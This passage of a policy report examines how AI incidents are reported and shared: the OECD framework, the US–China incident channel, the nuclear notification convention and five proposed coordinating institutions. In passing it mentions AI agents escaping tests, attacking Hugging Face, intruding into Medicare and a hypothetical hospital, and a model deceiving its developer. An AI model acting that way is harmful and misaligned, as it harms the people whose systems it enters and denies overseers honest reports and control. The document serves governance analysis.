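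### Common forms for incidents and company practices

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as what happened, which system was involved and how serious the harm was. Governments can adapt it to their own rules. The OECD wants reports from different countries to be comparable, so that officials can recognise when the same failure has occurred in, for example, Brazil and South Korea.

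The OECD's framework provides a form for reporting incidents but doesn't require anyone to report them, and a country that uses it can keep the completed reports to itself. Entries in the OECD's incident database come mainly from the news, so other governments could usually have read about the events already. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to be compatible with the OECD's work. That could matter more, because reports under the EU's rules are compulsory.

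The G7's Hiroshima process, named after the city that hosted the group's 2023 summit, began with a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard OECD questionnaire about how they follow the code. About 20 organisations published the first answers that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

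The Hiroshima reports describe company practices, such as how a developer tests models or handles incidents. The questionnaire isn't meant for announcing a new incident, like an agent escaping from a test. A foreign regulator could use the reports to find out which companies have an incident procedure, but would need another channel to learn about an actual incident.

Governments have a channel for sharing warnings about cyberattacks. Most countries have a national computer emergency team, and many of these teams exchange warnings through FIRST, a worldwide association, or regional groups such as APCERT in the Asia-Pacific. The teams could easily pass on a software flaw that an AI model had found. A report that a model had deceived its developer would fit much less naturally, because it might not involve an attack on anyone's network.

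### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and created a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had discussed AI a few days earlier, during trade talks. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

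The White House and Chinese accounts are nearly identical on AI, except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both are very short, and neither defines an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as "light on details" and says the two countries planned a separate memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries.

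Later promises went further, but most of them came from one side or were only spoken:

| What | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Written |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Written |
| Swift warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 10 November | Prepared speech by one side |
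| Exchanging good practices for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | Prepared speech by one side, as an expectation |
| Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, 20 November | Television interview |
| Some "joint guardrails" | President Trump, November | Spoken, without details |

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers the speech Bessent gave a week before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. It also reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's public summary of the planned dialogue didn't list the testing work that Bessent described.

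After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. China's account said, more broadly and vaguely, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

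A more precise precedent dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, so it would be more valuable if both sides confirmed it, but it would also be much harder to define, because militaries use AI for everything from choosing targets to ordering spare parts. Neither understanding covers when officials should send a warning.

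The incident channel was still mostly undefined shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's worry that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

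Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. To China, this could look like an attack by the US government. A quick message through the channel might prevent retaliation, but several things would have to happen first:

1. The company would have to realise that its own agent was responsible. OpenAI took about a week to do this after the attack on Hugging Face.
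2. It would have to tell the US government, although no federal law clearly requires this.
3. American officials would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report to a rival.
4. Chinese officials would have to believe them.

The first two steps depend on domestic monitoring and reporting, so the channel can't be faster than those. The fourth step may be the hardest, because a government that really had attacked the hospital would also call it an accident. Records that China could check would make the message more credible, but they might reveal how the American model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't expose sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. He warns that distrust could hinder even these.

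The word "incident" may also exclude early warnings. For example, the abilities Anthropic discovered in Mythos Preview were alarming, but they weren't obviously an incident.

### What the nuclear notification treaty adds

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Within five months, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October. It specifies most of what the US and China have yet to publish:

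| | Nuclear convention | US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety | An "incident", undefined |
| First message | The accident's nature, time and exact location | Not specified |
| Later information | Likely cause, what escaped, weather, radiation measurements and protective measures | Not specified |
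| Speed | "Forthwith", followed by updates | "Swift" in the American account, with no deadline |
| Recipients | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The other government |
| Contacts | Each country names an authority and a contact point | Not public |

The convention's record is mixed. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In April, however, South Korea complained that Japan had not properly warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. Japan didn't expect the water to harm other countries, and under the convention the country where the accident happens makes the first judgement about such harm.

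In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. Scientists later traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts were too small to endanger people in most of Europe, so the convention may not have required a report. Still, the case shows that a country can stay silent even when its neighbours have strong evidence.

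A treaty on AI incidents would be harder to enforce than one on nuclear accidents, because software leaves nothing like radiation for neighbouring countries to measure. A victim may not notice an agent's intrusion, as apparently happened with Medicare, or may not be able to tell which country it came from. A government could therefore more easily break a promise to report an incident without being caught. It would also be harder to define which incidents a government must report. Whether radioactive material has crossed a border is clear, but an American model may run on a server in Ireland for a customer in India, which makes it harder to say when an AI incident has crossed one.

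An easy lesson from the nuclear convention is to agree in advance on the contact points and the contents of the first message. The US and China could do both without settling their disagreements about AI.

### How many countries are ready?

Very few countries seem to have practised sending or receiving such warnings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed how ready 24 countries were to handle frontier AI risks, using public information up to 31 August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international AI governance, but fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises.

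The researchers answered yes-or-no questions about each country and then assigned it a grade on each of 22 indicators, without adding these up into an overall score. For cross-border notification, the grades were:

| Grade | What a country needed |
|---|---|
| S | A signed agreement with another country to share information on AI risks, a joint warning or guidance document, and a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
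| A | The exercise, and either the agreement or the joint document |
| B | Any one of the three |
| C | Only membership of an emergency network such as FIRST or APCERT |
| D | None of these |

Only grades S and A counted as "relatively stable", so a country had to take part in an exercise to qualify. The requirement is sensible because an exercise can reveal that nobody answers the contact number. But it also means the result doesn't measure how often governments warn each other. A country that regularly shared warnings in private but had never joined a public exercise would get a B at best.

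The US–China channel came too late to count. Even if it qualified as a signed agreement, it would earn only a B on its own.

Qiao and colleagues treated missing evidence as a no, which probably understates the readiness of secretive governments, and they excluded military uses of AI. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the assessment, and Chinese AI companies contributed to it, as did researchers from several other countries. These affiliations matter less than they would for a survey of opinions, because outsiders can check individual grades against the published criteria.

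Domestic reporting was just as weak. Only about a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and about 40% had them for emergency response. A government without such arrangements would often have no warning to send, and might not know what to do with one it received. Health officials already practise for this. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise, Polaris II, to test how information and staff would move between countries during a disease outbreak.

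## What institutions have been proposed to join these channels together?

The channels described so far are mostly separate. A developer can warn rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, give CAISI access to a model, send California a summary and write to the EU AI Office, but nobody is responsible for combining what these recipients know. Five proposals would make somebody responsible for at least part of that work, and each copies an arrangement from elsewhere.

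| Design | Who proposed it | Model | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) | The White House, July 2025 | Sharing centres for banks and utilities | No launch announced as of February |
| Coordinator for dual-use capabilities | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, June 2024 | Disclosure of software flaws | Not built |
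| Investigation board | Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, 2017 | US National Transportation Safety Board | Not built |
| Peer inspection | No single proposer | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Not built, though three developers plan a related body |
| White House Accord | The White House and six companies, September 2026 | Auditing of company accounts | First deadlines on 31 December |

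To compare them, suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds signs that it gives beginners new help in making a dangerous pathogen. The test was small, so the result could be a false alarm. Nobody has been harmed, so the finding isn't a critical safety incident under California's law, although the developer might have to mention it in its next quarterly summary to the state.

### A sharing centre for AI

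An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets firms in one sector pool what they know about threats. President Clinton encouraged industries to set them up in 1998, and banks opened theirs the next year. When a bank spots a new kind of attack, it can send the technical details to the centre, whose analysts remove the bank's name and alert the other members.

The White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief officials, who could then alert other businesses. In February 2026, a CISA official quoted in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) said the plan for the center was still "a pre-decisional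 memo". He knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating groups companies already had.

Other bodies have since taken on parts of the work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described a May proposal for the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, with CISA only helping. The June executive order gave the Treasury that job. In July the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CISA has also been absent from public discussions of the Super Intelligence Force. In Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), experts said CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

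Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants to restore CISA's role. It proposes adding AI to the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors and putting CISA in charge of the new sector's cybersecurity. Developers would get federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and incident response. But in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), a former homeland security official said that naming a lead agency would start a turf war.

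Existing ISACs have a mixed record. When attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks used their ISAC to exchange details of the attacks and defences. But by the early 2020s only a few hundred of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems had joined the water industry's ISAC, though those few hundred included many of the largest. The ISAC for state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging members. Organisations with small budgets, which most need help, are the most likely to drop out.

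An AI-ISAC would probably do little about the biological finding. The Action Plan describes a centre for "AI-security threat information", and a model's knowledge of biology may not count as that. If it did, other members could hear about the finding within days, but the developer could also withhold it. Health agencies and companies that make synthetic DNA might not be members. The comparison with banking is also weak here. Banks share warnings partly because the same criminals attack all of them, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model isn't under attack.

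### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme for cases like the biological one. Dual-use capabilities are roughly what the Frontier Model Forum calls capabilities of concern, although the same abilities can often help defenders. The researchers interviewed 66 experts and revised the scheme as they went.

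A report would travel like this:

1. **Finder.** A developer, an outside tester or another researcher finds evidence of the ability and reports it to the coordinator. A finder outside the company also tells the developer.
2. **Coordinator.** An office with legal protection, ideally inside the government, judges how serious the report is.
3. **Agencies.** The coordinator assigns the report to an agency responsible for that kind of risk. For a serious ability, it brings several agencies together in a working group.
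4. **Defenders.** The agencies and others who can reduce the danger act before the news becomes public. They could include the developer, its rivals, cloud companies and DNA manufacturers.

O'Brien and colleagues started from four gaps in the American system:

| Gap | What was wrong in 2024 | What the scheme offers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests were weak, and experts disagreed about which abilities were dangerous | More money for government testing, but no full solution |
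| Reporting | Finders had reasons not to tell the government | Legal protection, clear procedures and stronger reporting duties |
| Coordination | The existing reporting rules limited how the government could use the information | One office to receive reports and pass them on |
| Defence | Nobody clearly owned some risks, such as models that deceive people | A lead agency for each kind of risk |

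In the biological case, the coordinator could learn of the finding on the day the developer reported it, and health officials could hear of it soon afterwards. They could have other developers' models tested for the same ability and ask DNA manufacturers to improve their screening. The developer could delay releasing its model. Under a voluntary version of the scheme, though, the developer could choose not to report the finding. A coordinator could also wrongly judge the finding unimportant and not pass it on.

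The scheme gives defenders extra time only if dangerous people either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Both conditions hold at first for an unreleased model, but the second fails once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

Software offers a useful test of the general approach. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre. Intel and other companies secretly prepared fixes for about six months, and Intel later told Congress that it knew of no attacks using the flaws. But Intel hadn't warned the US government's cyber response team, which learned of the flaws when they became public in January 2018. So secrecy can give companies time to make repairs, but a company that chooses whom to tell may omit someone important, as Anthropic arguably did when it gave CISA only a briefing on Mythos Preview.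 With a coordinator, the company would no longer make that choice.

The comparison fails at the repair stage because a software company can often patch a flaw within 90 days, while developing a vaccine or changing how an industry screens its orders usually takes longer. During that time, other developers may train models with the same ability.

The scheme also lost its legal basis seven months after O'Brien and colleagues published it, when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order whose reporting rules it built on. The nearest replacement is the early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force, but it isn't clear that a worrying biology test result would qualify. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI "threat fusion center", a term that usually means an office where analysts from several agencies combine their information.

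### An investigation board

Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB can demand evidence, and it lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute engineers to an investigation, but not lawyers. In its final report, the NTSB gives a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order a change. Courts can't admit the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

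The United States has already tried a similar board to investigate hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022, with members from government and industry but no power to compel evidence. Its 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese hack of American officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into phone companies. Unlike the NTSB, which is established by law, the board existed only by executive order.

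No such board exists for AI. The closest thing so far was when staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited what they could cover. A board with the power to demand evidence wouldn't have needed the company's permission.

The board would be a poor fit for the biological finding because there would be no accident to investigate. If its remit included near-misses, it might open a case after somebody reported the finding, then publish a year later. It could recommend, but not require, that the developer delay the model. The developer would struggle to suppress evidence once an investigation had begun, but could prevent one from starting by not reporting the finding.

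By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, though some took a very long time. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that stop trains automatically. Railways finished installing them on the required lines only in 2020, after Congress had made them compulsory.

Planes also differ from AI models in ways that matter to investigators. A crash is obvious and leaves wreckage, but nobody may notice an AI agent's mistake. An airliner can stay in service for decades, so a report on its design remains useful, but a developer may have retired an AI model by the time a year-long investigation ends. Lessons about management, such as who has the authority to stop a test, would last longer.

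### Inspection by peers

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged their employer to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open there, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

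American nuclear companies responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks inspecting each plant and then grades it. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Between inspections, INPO also circulates lessons from incidents. It keeps its inspection reports from the public but lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, read them.

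The plants became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO was not the only cause, because the regulator also tightened its rules and owners earned more when their plants kept running. Inspections by both INPO and the regulator missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

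Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change the company's leadership, and senior executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when a regulator had already shown it would act.

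For AI, the closest plan is the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch, although it is modeled on FINRA. If it copied INPO instead, a visiting team might not see the biological result for up to two years. If members also had to report such findings between visits, other developers could hear about the result within days and check their own models. But the members could agree to keep the finding from the public, and perhaps from officials.

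Peer inspection would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer from another utility didn't work for a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see valuable secrets, and both companies would need antitrust advice. AI also has no regulator like the nuclear one, which can close any American plant under clear rules.

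*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. An examiner already in the building could learn of the biological result almost immediately, and wouldn't work for a rival.

### The White House Accord

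Of the five designs, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has companies committed to dates. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not signatories. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

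1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into other computer systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

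The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practices. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws but creates no legal duty. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

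| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing. The board meeting is also only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what counts as a pass.

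In the biological case, the company's team could learn of the result the same day, and the company could stop the release immediately. The auditor and the board committee might not hear about it until their next review. None of the four layers involves telling a government, another developer or a DNA manufacturer. Managers could suppress the finding by keeping it from the auditor, and the company could keep it private even if the auditor saw it.

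The layers closely resemble the controls on a listed company's accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to expose. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors. In 2023 that board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of the audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

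AI auditors don't yet have this kind of supervision. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole" in the accord. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules, but Enron is a good reason to take her point seriously. AI auditors also have a harder task than accountants, who can compare a company's accounts with bank statements under detailed rules. No agreed test can show that a model will behave well in situations its developer hasn't tried.

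### How the designs compare

Several of these entries depend on choices that nobody has made yet, such as whether Congress would give an investigation board the power to demand evidence.

| | Coverage | Compulsion | Confidentiality | Speed | Power to act | Exposure to industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Mainly security threats | None | Members and officials | Hours to days | Members protect themselves | High, since members supply the information |
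| Dual-use coordinator | Dangerous abilities | Possible, if Congress requires reports | Selected agencies and defenders | Days | Agencies and the developer | Moderate, since developers hold most of the evidence |
| Investigation board | Incidents, perhaps near-misses | Can demand evidence, if the law allows | Private evidence, public report | Months or years | Recommendations | Low to moderate, depending on who sits on it |
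| Peer inspection | A company's general safety practices | Pressure from peers and insurers | Members, perhaps the regulator | Days for alerts, up to two years for inspections | Poor grades | Very high |
| White House Accord | Controls at six companies | None in law | The company and its auditor | Same day inside the company | The company can stop its own model | Very high, since the company hires the auditor |

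The coordinator and the accord would work best together for the biological finding. The accord would get the result to people who can stop the model, and the coordinator would tell those who must prepare for the next developer's model to have the same ability. An investigation board would be more useful after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and an ISAC after a theft or a hack.

### Capture, cost and secrecy

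Industry could come to control any of these bodies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling, modelled on INPO. The commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute shouldn't run the new institute because it also lobbied for the industry, but oil companies set up their safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute.

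*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to some industrial plants instead of letting the plants choose and pay them. They paid these auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants polluted less. The White House Accord could adopt the same rules, though there are far fewer qualified AI auditors to assign, and rechecking a model evaluation is much harder than taking a second pollution reading.

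**These bodies could also help the largest developers keep out smaller ones.** An audit that is a minor expense for OpenAI could be a serious one for a start-up. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined proposals from five large companies and noted objections from competitors, advocates and governments. But large companies also disagree with each other. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, opposed a federal version of the Standards Authority. Tying the requirements to how dangerous a model is, as the framework with resident examiners does, would spare most small firms. A small firm with a very dangerous model would still have to pay, as it probably should.

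Another body could also require developers to file another report, on top of those they must already send to several states and the EU. A coordinator would reduce the work only if these authorities agreed to accept copies of one report. Even then, it could receive more reports than it could handle. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies will report almost everything if the definitions are vague and they could be liable for not reporting. They point to the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives.

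The most serious objection to a coordinator is that a thief could use its files to learn which models could do the most damage. In January 2024 hackers got into a system that held chemical plants' security plans, even though it was run by CISA, the agency responsible for protecting such information. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything.

A coordinator could limit the damage by storing very little. For the biological finding, it needs to know which model the developer tested, what general kind of help the model gave, how confident the developer is and whom to call. The model's answers could stay with the developer, where government scientists could examine them. But with so little information, the coordinator might not notice that three developers had found the same problem in different models, and spotting shared problems is one of the main reasons for having a coordinator.
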